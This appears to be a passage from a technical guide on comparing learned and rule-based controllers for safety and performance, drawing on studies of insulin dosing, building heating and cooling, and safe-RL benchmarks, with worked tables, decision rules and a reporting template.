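A *safety filter*, or shield, checks each action a controller proposes and blocks or replaces it if it looks unsafe. Kwon and colleagues propose a filter that pairs each of the policy's most probable insulin doses with every possible meal size. For each pair, a separate model predicts the patient's glucose for up to two hours. If the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the filter makes that pair much less likely to be chosen. When current glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the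 filter recommends fast-acting carbohydrates and discourages insulin, whatever the model predicts. When it is between 60 and 80, the filter switches the predictions off, because small errors in that range had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin above 70, where low glucose begins. If the model overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL, a prediction that stays above 80 means that true glucose stays above 70. The researchers prove that an action passing this check is at least as likely to be safe as the model's error is to stay within the margin. That probability depends on how well the model predicts for a new patient, so distribution shift can affect the filter too. The model reduces this problem by blending several learned patterns of glucose change, with weights fitted to the patient's recent data. The policy does not adapt in this way, so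 some of the filter's benefit comes from using new information.

The paper's headline figure is a gain of 13–14% in time in range for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. In the results tables, only type 2 patients with a pump had gains that large, at 14.2 percentage points for PPO-Lagrangian and 13.5 for CPO. The gains were 8.1 and 4.7 points for type 1 patients, and 4.5 and 5.2 points for type 2 patients without a pump. Across the three groups, the gains average 8.9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.8 for CPO. A further test covering all three groups found smaller gains of 5.6 and 3.5 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

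The rule-based filter blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, forces a snack below 70, and forces a dose above 250 unless plenty of insulin is still active. These are the results for type 1 patients:

| Policy and filter | Time in range | Risk | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no filter | 81.7% | 4.8 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, rule-based filter | 82.7% | 6.0 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
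| CPO, predictive filter | 86.9% | 3.2 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no filter | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, rule-based filter | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, predictive filter | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The predictive filter gave the best time in range and the lowest risk. But the rule-based filter prevented more low-glucose events, especially with CPO, so someone mainly concerned with preventing them could reasonably prefer it. The rule-based filter's drawback is that a forced dose can push glucose too low, which triggers a forced snack and sends glucose back up.

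### Giving the filter its share of the credit

When a learned controller runs with a safety filter, its safety record belongs to the combination. A tester who wants to know what each part contributed needs four tests: the rule and the learned policy, each with and without the same filter. These invented figures for a heating system show why:

| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Hours in violation |
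|---|---|---|
| Rule | 100 | 10 |
| Rule with filter | 103 | 3 |
| Learned | 88 | 25 |
| Learned with filter | 95 | 4 |

The filtered learned policy has 60% fewer violations than the plain rule because of the filter, not because of learning. Without the filter, the learned policy is the least safe of the four controllers. When both use the filter, the rule is slightly safer, but the learned policy may still be the better choice because it uses 8% less electricity.

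The tester should also log both the action $a_t$ that the controller proposed and the action $\tilde{a}_t$ that the equipment carried out. The intervention rate is the share of steps at which they differ:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\tilde{a}_t \ne a_t]$$

A filter that rarely intervenes may still be important, because its few interventions may have prevented every serious failure. Running the policy without the filter in simulation would show whether they did. In the diabetes study, the predictive filter triggered on about 28% of decisions for PPO-Lagrangian and 29% for CPO. The policies depended heavily on this filter, although a trigger doesn't always change the final recommendation because the filter changes the probabilities of actions.

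A safety filter need not reduce the return. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call a filter perfect if it leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if the system can avoid failure forever afterwards. The best return with a perfect filter therefore equals the best return that any controller could earn without ever failing. A policy trained and run with the filter can approach that return if the training algorithm converges.

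Real filters are approximate. In two simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues tested a filter that used a neural network to judge whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations during training, but two learning algorithms without a filter had more. Another filter simulated the car's next moves and allowed an action only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. It had no violations over five training seeds. The proof also assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

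A policy trained with a safety filter can also be unsafe without it. The reward depends on the action the filter lets through, so a dangerous proposal earns the same reward as its safe replacement. The policy then has no incentive to stop proposing dangerous actions, and could fail as soon as the filter is removed or stops working. The log of proposed actions would show this problem while the filter is still on.

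On real equipment, even an approved action may never take effect. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in an occupied house in Indiana, where controllers sent temperature settings to the thermostat over the internet. When the connection failed, the thermostat could keep its old setting. A log that recorded the new setting would then show a change the controller hadn't made, and a controller trained on that log would learn from false data. The researchers recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat to confirm the change.

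### Alternating controllers in two commercial buildings

A field trial avoids simulator errors but can't repeat the same day with a different controller. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, therefore ran the cooling plant with their learned controller one day and Trane's rule-based controller the next, for three months at each of two sites. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation gives both controllers each day of the week once every two weeks.

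The plant's condition at a handover partly depends on the previous controller's decisions, so the researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each handover. Systems that hold heat longer need more time. In the Brussels simulation, where heat stays in the floor and walls, Liebeskind and colleagues ran the house for seven days before each test period, so switching controllers daily would suit such a house poorly.

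Alternation doesn't guarantee equal weather. Suppose two identical controllers each use 100 kWh in a mild hour and 200 in a hot one. If one gets 60% mild hours and the other 40%, they average 140 and 160 kWh, an apparent saving of 12.5%. Luo and colleagues therefore sorted the hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. With $h_b$ for the hours spent in group $b$ and $\bar{E}_b$ for a controller's average energy use there, the weighted difference is

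$$D = \frac{\sum_b h_b\,(\bar{E}_b^{\text{rule}} - \bar{E}_b^{\text{learned}})}{\sum_b h_b}$$

The learned controller saved about 9% at a university and 13% in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers give no confidence interval for either figure. Trane had already tuned the rule-based controller, so the savings over an ordinary, untuned plant might be larger. But the learned controller did best in cool weather and at low load, so the figures may not hold for a whole summer. It also kept learning, and engineers fixed its software during the tests, so the results cover several versions of the controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two live experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

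To measure safety, the researchers recorded how often each controller stayed within 24 limits on measurements such as water temperature. The learned controller did so at about the same rate as the rule-based controller, so the trial supports the claim that it used less energy with similar safety. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight, and the researchers loosened some of them. The researchers inferred occupants' comfort from these limits and reported no survey of the occupants.

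The rule was also the fallback. It took over automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and staff could switch back to it at any time. An operator then had to restore the learned controller by hand.

Such hand-backs are sensible, but they can distort a comparison. If the learned controller hands difficult afternoons to the rule-based one, its own average improves. Matching by temperature and load removes only part of this effect. A trial report should state the conditions for handing back control, count how often it happened, and compare the controllers over all the days assigned to each, including hours when the other one took over. Luo and colleagues state the conditions but give no count.

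### One house over two winters

In the trial by Mulayim and colleagues, MPC and the house's usual thermostat schedule alternated during the winter of 2022–23, but the learned controller ran in January and February 2025. Any change in the house or its heat pump between those periods could have affected the learned controller's result, so its comparison with the schedule is weaker than MPC's. After excluding days with missing data or less than 20 hours of operation, the researchers had 65 days for the schedule and 23 each for MPC and the learned controller.

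They adjusted for weather by fitting a straight line to each controller's daily electricity use against outdoor temperature. After this adjustment, MPC saved 18.1% (95% interval 4 to 31%) and the learned controller saved 20.9% (3 to 38%). The learned controller therefore saved 2.8 percentage points more, but the interval for that difference runs from 25 points in favour of the learned controller to 20 points in favour of MPC, so the trial was far too short to show which saves more.

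This adjustment gives a controller credit for letting the house get colder. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. MPC's saving fell to 11.3% and the learned controller's to 8.0%, which reversed their order, although the difference was again small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the learned controller's original saving came from keeping the house cooler.

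| Controller | Average indoor temperature | Predicted share of people dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Usual schedule | 19.9 °C | 7.3% |
| MPC | 19.1 °C | 9.9% |
| Learned | 18.3 °C | 13.5% |

The last column comes from a standard formula for thermal comfort, and engineers usually accept values up to 10%. The occupants could also fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times under the learned controller. The first time was on the controller's second day, when it had let the house get quite cold. The other two times, the room was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day, so a count of deviations from the requested temperature would not have included either. The paper doesn't say how many surveys the occupants filled in under MPC or the usual schedule.

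Both MPC and the learned controller ran with a simple safety filter that blocked any thermostat setting below 17 °C. Using the same filter makes the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't report how often the filter blocked a setting, so a reader can't tell whether the learned controller would have kept the house above 17 °C without it.

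## Deciding when one controller wins on return and the other on safety

Before weighing one score against the other, a tester should check whether there is a conflict at all. Controller A *dominates* controller B if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. With $J$ for performance (higher is better) and $C$ for total safety cost, this means

$$J_A \ge J_B \quad\text{and}\quad C_A \le C_B, \quad\text{with at least one of them strict.}$$

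A controller is on the frontier if no other available controller dominates it.

In the Brussels house, SAC trained at a penalty weight of 2 dominates the PI baseline, and the constrained MPC dominates SAC-Lagrangian. A household choosing among the ten controllers in the earlier table needs to consider only the five on the frontier: never heating, SAC at a weight of 2, MPC at a weight of 2, the constrained MPC, and SAC at a weight of 100.

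Sometimes the rule dominates. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, Julian Ruddick compares controllers for the same simulated house over six combinations of electricity tariff and heating period. The reinforcement-learning, MPC and PI results come from an earlier study. For each combination, Ruddick subtracted the lowest spending and the lowest discomfort that any controller achieved, then averaged what was left:

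| Controller | Extra spending (€/m²) | Extra discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.266 | 24.4 |
| PI rule | 0.208 | 6.1 |
| MPC | 0.037 | 2.9 |
| Learned decision tree | 0.033 | 0.4 |

The rule was cheaper and more comfortable than the average reinforcement-learning controller, so no penalty weight could reverse their order. Ruddick suggests that people may start to notice discomfort at about 7 kelvin-hours a week, or one extra hour a day at one degree outside the band. If the totals cover the simulator's usual two-week test periods, that threshold becomes 14 kelvin-hours, and 24.4 is still well above it.

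The 24.4 is an average over four algorithms with different inputs, actions and time steps, and its standard deviation is 23.5. Some of these variants may have done as well as the rule. An operator would install only one of them, so it is fairer to compare the rule with the variant that did best on validation runs.

The decision tree came from a search over small sets of if-then rules. In one scenario, the best tree kept the room at about 21.2 °C, just above the 21 °C limit for occupied hours, which is a rule an engineer could have written by hand.

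If one controller wins on return and the other on safety, the tester needs a rule for choosing between them. Four rules are common, and the tester should pick one before seeing the results, as with the main safety measure.

### A pass mark on safety

A pass mark is a limit on safety cost. The tester discards every controller that exceeds it and picks the best performer among the rest. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares algorithms this way, checking the limit before the reward. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes the approach by making only policies that meet the limits eligible for the frontier. Under that definition, a controller gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires.

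In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues count a win when an algorithm earns the highest reward among those with a safety cost below the limit of 25. P3O, which raises its penalty when the cost is over the limit, won most often, in eight of 24 cases, but it exceeded the limit in seven. The Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded it only once but won only twice. Someone who wants an algorithm that usually stays under the limit should look at how often each one does so, as well as how often it wins.

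The winner can depend on a tiny change in the limit. These are results from the easiest level of the task in which a small robot drives to goals among hazards:

| Algorithm | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 |
| PPO, reward only | 36.6 | 100.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| PPO with safety cost subtracted | 27.1 | 10.2 |

At a safety cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian wins and FOCOPS fails. FOCOPS wins at a limit of 26, and the PPO that subtracts safety cost from its reward wins at 24. With ten seeds, the confidence intervals on this task are around 5% of the average, so a test can't reliably distinguish 24.9 from 25.1. A sensible precaution is to require the upper end of the interval, not just the average, to be below the limit.

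Rescoring old runs at a new limit is also unfair to algorithms trained to meet the old one. PPO-Lagrangian was trained with a limit of 25 and ended just below it. With a limit of 24, it would probably have settled just below 24 and lost little reward. When Tomilin and colleagues retrained it at limits of 15, 25 and 35, it adapted to each. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it.

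Some researchers reject positive limits for serious harms. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that there is no acceptable amount of catastrophic failure, so training should aim for zero. They report the share of episodes without any violation, along with a "safe reward" that counts every episode with a violation as zero:

$$\text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$$

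When they mark the best safe reward for each task, they consider only methods that avoid violations in at least 50% of episodes. The results for a harder version of the goal task show how much that figure matters:

| Method | Safe reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 34% |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% |
| RCPO | −0.01 | 85% |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 88% |

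SB-TRPO, the researchers' own method, wins at a pass mark of 50%, but FOCOPS would win at 30% and TRPO-Lagrangian at 70%. At 80%, every method that passes has a negative safe reward. A 50% pass mark allows a method to fail in half of all episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no catastrophic failure is acceptable. That mark is adequate for ranking research methods on a hard task but would be far too low for a robot near people.

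Safe reward is also misleading when returns are negative, because replacing an unsafe episode's negative return with zero improves the score. CPO's average return on this task was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3. Heating returns are always negative, so this measure would favour a heating controller that violated the band in every episode.

Benchmark designers also choose limits that reveal differences between methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a test with the same limit of 20 on every task. On two of the tasks, the returns of all methods fell to nearly zero, too close to compare. An operator has no reason to loosen a limit to make methods easier to compare. The limit should be based on the harm to be prevented, for example by following a clinical guideline for low glucose, or on the record of the controller already in use.

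Liebeskind and colleagues used the PI baseline's violation as the limit when they tuned their constrained learners. If we applied a limit of 59 kelvin-hours a fortnight to the test results, we would choose SAC at a weight of 2 from the earlier table. We would choose MPC at a weight of 2 if the limit were 10, and the constrained MPC if it were 5. Only SAC at a weight of 100 meets a limit of 4, and no controller meets a limit of 3.

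A pass mark prevents energy savings from offsetting a safety failure, and it is easy to explain to people who will live with the result. Its weakness is that it treats a controller far below the limit the same as one just below it.

### Comparing controllers at the same level of violation

A tester can adjust one controller until both have the same total violation and then compare performance, which avoids having to choose a weight for violations or a cut-off. A rule usually has a margin that the tester can change, such as how far the setpoint is above the lower limit. The tester can retrain a learned controller with a different penalty weight. This tuning should use separate validation runs.

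*Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies* (Sanchez and Cai, 2025) simulates the cooling of a 100-square-metre office where electricity is nearly three times as expensive from noon to 6 p.m. as at other times. A good controller cools the building before noon and lets it warm up slightly in the afternoon. The baseline is an MPC that minimises energy use at each step, and in practice it keeps the room at the upper temperature limit whenever it needs cooling, much like a thermostat.

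The table shows cost savings relative to that controller. Violation is the number of degrees outside the band, summed over a month of 15-minute steps, so four units equal one degree-hour.

| Controller | Saved | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 26.2% | 155.4 |
| MPC that minimises spending | 22.5% | 0 |
| CPO with a linear policy | 16.1% | 1.3 |
| CPO with a neural network | 12.3% | 4.2 |
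| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 9.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 8.4% | 0.36 |

PPO at the lowest weight seems to save more than twice as much as CPO with a neural network, but its violation is 37 times as large. The MPC that minimises spending has a perfect model of the building, and Sanchez and Cai treat its 22.5% saving as the most a controller can achieve without violations. PPO's savings above that level must therefore come from reduced comfort.

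PPO comes closest to CPO's violation of 4.2 at a weight of 1, where its own violation is 5.5. At that weight CPO saves more too, so PPO loses its advantage. Sanchez and Cai also tried ten weights between 0.1 and 1, each with ten training seeds. PPO saved more than CPO only at weights up to 0.4, where PPO's violation was at least 30.

The level at which the tester matches the controllers and the choice of performance measure can both affect the result. If the office could tolerate only 1 unit of violation a month, both versions of CPO in the table would fail, while PPO at a weight of 10 would pass. CPO with a linear policy cut spending by 16.1% but used 30% more electricity than the comparison controller, because cooling early wastes some energy. An operator who wanted to cut electricity use would keep the comparison controller.

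The results for the Brussels house allow only half of a matched comparison. Lowering SAC's weight from 2 until its violation rose to the PI loop's 59 kelvin-hours would slightly increase its electricity savings. The study doesn't test the other half, which is raising the PI loop's setpoint until its violation fell to SAC's 13 kelvin-hours.

A matched comparison is the best way to find out which controller uses energy more efficiently. But it takes extra runs, and some controllers can't reach the chosen level. Controllers matched on one safety measure can still differ on others, such as the worst excursion.

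### A price for each violation avoided

With a stated price, the tester decides how much extra electricity is worth using to avoid one unit of violation. When controller B is safer than A but uses more electricity, the price of switching from A to B is

$$\frac{E_B - E_A}{C_A - C_B}$$

where $E$ is electricity use. This is the break-even weight in physical units. If people would pay at least that much, B is the better choice.

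In the Brussels house, SAC-Lagrangian uses 0.31 kWh more per square metre than the PI loop over a fortnight and avoids 51.6 kelvin-hours of being too cold. That is about 0.006 kWh per square metre for each kelvin-hour avoided, or 1.2 kWh for the whole house. At an assumed electricity price of €0.30 per kWh, the family would pay about 35 cents to avoid an hour at one degree too cold, which many families would accept.

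But SAC at a weight of 2 is also available, and it uses less electricity than the PI loop. Switching from that controller to SAC-Lagrangian takes 0.70 kWh more per square metre and avoids only 5.6 kelvin-hours. Each kelvin-hour avoided now takes about 0.13 kWh per square metre, or 24 kWh for the house, about twenty times the previous figure. At the same tariff, that would cost the family about €7.

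Both calculations are correct, but they compare SAC-Lagrangian with different baselines. Ordinary SAC achieves 46 of the 51.6 kelvin-hours of SAC-Lagrangian's improvement over the PI loop, and it uses less electricity than the PI loop. SAC-Lagrangian's extra electricity yields only the remaining 5.6. The comparison should therefore start from the best alternative on the frontier, because a weak baseline can hide how much extra electricity a safety improvement requires.

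SAC-Lagrangian itself isn't on the frontier, so a household willing to pay for more comfort should look at other controllers. Starting from SAC at a weight of 2, the steps along the frontier are:

| Next controller | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) | Extra kWh per kelvin-hour avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 | – |
| MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 | 1.5 |
| Constrained MPC | 2.30 | 4.34 | 13 |
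| SAC, w = 100 | 3.10 | 3.80 | 280 |

A household that would use up to 5 kWh to avoid a kelvin-hour should choose MPC at a weight of 2. One that would use up to 20 kWh should choose the constrained MPC, and almost no household would take the last step.

Liebeskind and colleagues found the same steep rise when they changed each controller's weight gradually. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one kelvin-hour took 0.08 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Moving from a weight of 2 to the constrained versions took 13 kWh for MPC, 24 for SAC and 75 for DDPG. A single figure for the energy needed to improve comfort in this house would therefore mean little without the level of comfort it applies to.

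The highest values of kWh per kelvin-hour are also the least certain, because they come from dividing by a small difference. The gap between SAC and SAC-Lagrangian is 5.6 kelvin-hours, with a standard error of about 3 from five training seeds each. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 kelvin-hours, which would put the ratio at 12 kWh per kelvin-hour or more. For DDPG, the gap is only 1.6 kelvin-hours with a standard error of about 4, so its ratio of 75 kWh per kelvin-hour is close to meaningless.

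Setting a price also requires deciding what discomfort is worth. Sanchez and Cai note that this is hard because people differ in how they perceive and tolerate heat and cold. Researchers often choose a penalty weight for convenience, without intending it as a price. The objective in the residential energy study adds 100 times the discomfort to 192 times the spending. The house has 192 square metres, so the second number probably converts euros per square metre into euros. If so, the objective values one kelvin-hour of discomfort at €100. A weight that high may be useful for training a controller to maintain comfort, but few families would agree to pay that much. The reinforcement-learning controllers trained with these weights still had the worst comfort.

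The main advantage of pricing is that it accounts for the size of every difference. A controller slightly above a safety limit can still win if it saves a lot, and one far below the limit gets credit for the extra safety. Pricing suits harms that people already trade against money, such as mild discomfort or compressor wear.

### Comparing whole frontiers

The tester can also publish results at many settings of each controller and let the reader choose. Liebeskind and colleagues did this with twelve weights, then counted how often one method's frontier dominated the other's results.

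For each test period, they joined one method's neighbouring undominated results with straight lines to form a frontier, as in the earlier coin-toss example. They then checked whether, for each of the other method's results, some point on this frontier had no more electricity use and no more violation. They left out the four lowest weights, at which at least one method kept the heating off. That left eight weights in three periods, or 24 results per method.

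| Comparison | Two cold periods | Mildest period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC results dominated by MPC | 9 of 16 | 3 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| MPC results dominated by SAC | 1 of 16 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 24 |
| DDPG results dominated by MPC | 13 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 17 of 24 |
| MPC results dominated by DDPG | 0 of 16 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 24 |

MPC was clearly ahead in cold weather, and SAC was ahead in the mildest period. But in the mildest period each method dominated some of the other's results, so their frontiers must cross. Which method is better then depends on how much violation the household accepts.

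MPC probably did better in the cold partly because it had more information. Unlike the learned controllers, it estimates the hidden temperatures of the walls and floor and receives a 24-hour forecast of the heat from people and appliances. The study doesn't explain why SAC did better in mild weather, and that result comes from a single fortnight, so it might not hold in other mild periods.

A count of dominated results doesn't show how large the differences are. At a weight of 2, the three methods differed by at most 2% in electricity use, whereas switching to the constrained versions raised it by 7% to 33%. In this house, the choice of weight mattered more than the choice of method. When two frontiers are this close, it is reasonable to choose on practical grounds such as computing time. MPC took about four seconds per decision and the learned controllers took 22 microseconds, although both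 are fast enough to act every 15 minutes.

Publishing the frontier lets readers with different priorities use the same study, and it prevents a researcher from picking the weight that favours a preferred method. However, it requires many training runs. With two learning algorithms, twelve weights and five seeds, the study needed 120 final runs, in addition to the searches for good settings. The operator still has to pick a single controller, using a limit or a price.

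### Whether every limit has a price

Behind the choice between a pass mark and a price is a disagreement about whether some harms should ever be traded for savings.

The case for trading starts from the standard theory of rational choice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which a single reward can represent a person's goals. One of them, *continuity*, says that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is a probability $p$ at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on the other two:

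$$B \;\sim\; p\,A + (1-p)\,C$$

Suppose A is a week of excellent glucose control, B is a week of mediocre control and C is death from low blood glucose. Continuity implies that the patient would accept some risk of C, perhaps one in a billion, to get A instead of B. The same reasoning gives an indifference point for crashes in driving. Supporters of this view can point out that people accept such risks whenever they drive to work.

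They can also argue that a fixed limit still trades energy against discomfort, but at an unstated rate. Suppose one building uses 280 kWh to avoid a kelvin-hour of discomfort because its limit is strict, while another leaves a kelvin-hour that 2 kWh would avoid because its limit is loose. Moving some of the electricity from the first building to the second would reduce total discomfort for the same energy. Someone who cares about discomfort should want that, and the opportunity is visible only when both buildings are compared at a common rate.

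The opposing view rejects continuity for some harms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds on an older result that without continuity, preferences need an ordered list of scores instead of one number. If safety comes first in this *lexicographic* order, the controller with the better safety score wins, and performance matters only when the safety scores are equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single reward can't represent goals that a person considers impossible to compare on a common scale. A designer who uses a single reward therefore takes a side in this argument, even if unintentionally.

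A weighted sum of return and safety also doesn't account for who bears the harm, so a hospital's savings can offset a patient's injury even though the patient gets none of the savings. Setting the weight on harm too low is especially damaging with a learned controller, because training pushes the controller to exploit the low weight.

A strict lexicographic order is hard to use with test results, though. Two measured safety scores are almost never exactly equal, so performance would hardly ever count. In the Brussels house, this order would select SAC with a weight of 100 over the constrained MPC, and the household would use 35% more electricity to avoid half a kelvin-hour a fortnight. When failures are rare, the ranking might depend on a single unlucky run.

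A pass mark fixes this by treating every controller below the limit as equally safe. The limit for a catastrophic outcome has to be a rate, such as one failure in 10,000 patient-weeks, because no finite test can show that the rate is zero. People who prefer to subtract a penalty from the return for each violation might see that rate as an implicit penalty. The two methods still differ when circumstances change. If electricity became ten times as expensive, someone using a fixed penalty would accept a colder house, while someone using a limit would not.

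For room temperature, compressor wear and slow websites, weighing harm against return seems right to me, because people make these trades every day and refusing to state the weight only makes it arbitrary. For deaths and serious injuries, a limit is the safer choice, because people find it hard to agree on a weight and a mistake can't be undone. Many tasks involve both kinds of harm, so a tester can apply a limit to the serious ones first and weight the rest. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that many problems are easier to specify with several objectives than with one, which fits either approach.

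### A one-page report

The template below covers what a reader needs to check a decision. Its entries are for the Brussels house, where the decision is whether to replace the PI loop with SAC-Lagrangian.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | PI loop with its setpoint 0.2 °C above the lower edge of the band, the margin that came with the test case; no search for a better one |
| Learned controller | SAC-Lagrangian, tuned in 128 trials on separate periods; five training seeds |
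| Information | Learned controller: weather and band forecasts up to 12 hours ahead. PI loop: no forecasts |
| Test conditions | Three simulated 14-day periods outside summer; one house; perfect forecasts |
| Electricity per fortnight | PI loop 2.50 kWh/m²; learned 2.81 (standard deviation 0.03 between seeds) |
| Violation per fortnight | PI loop 59.1 kelvin-hours; learned 7.5 (standard deviation 3.3) |
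| Worst excursion and longest run | Not reported |
| Catastrophic failures | Not defined |
| Safety filter or fallback | None described |
| Does either dominate? | No |
| Price of switching | 1.2 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided |
| Decision rule | At most 14 kelvin-hours per fortnight, then the least electricity |
| Other candidates | MPC at a weight of 2: 2.16 kWh/m² and 6.5 kelvin-hours |
| Decision | Replace the PI loop, but with MPC |
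| What could change it | Forecast errors; a PI loop that starts heating before the band tightens |

The limit of 14 kelvin-hours doubles Ruddick's 7 kelvin-hours a week to cover a fortnight. It is an illustration here, and in a real test the household would agree on the limit beforehand. The PI loop exceeds it by a wide margin and SAC-Lagrangian stays within it, so SAC-Lagrangian would win if these were the only two candidates. However, MPC, in the row for other candidates, is better than SAC-Lagrangian on both scores, which changes the decision.

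SAC at a weight of 2 uses even less electricity than MPC, and its average violation of 13.1 is just below the limit of 14. But the standard deviation between seeds is 5.9, so some of its policies probably exceed the limit. The household could still choose SAC after testing the policy it planned to install.

Two rows have no result, so before installing any of these controllers, the tester should rerun the simulations and record the lowest temperature.

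### Questions for a paper that reports only a higher reward

Many papers say little more than that the learned controller earned a higher reward than the rule-based baseline. A reader can put these questions to the paper, or to its authors:

- Which terms does the reward contain, and what is the penalty weight? At what weight would the ranking reverse?
- How often, for how long and how badly did each controller break its limits, in physical units?
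- Who chose the rule's settings, and for what objective? Would a different margin or target give the rule the same result?
- Did both controllers have the same forecasts, measurements and limits on their actions?
- How much would the learned controller save if both had the same total violation?
- How many policies did the researchers train, how did they choose the one they tested, and what happened in its worst run?
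- Did a safety filter or a backup controller ever take over, and did the baseline have the same protection?
- Did the test include any conditions that were absent from training?

If the authors will answer only one request, the most useful one is for a file that lists each reward term and each violation separately for every test run. With that file, a reader can check for dominance, calculate the break-even weight and find the worst run without retraining anything.
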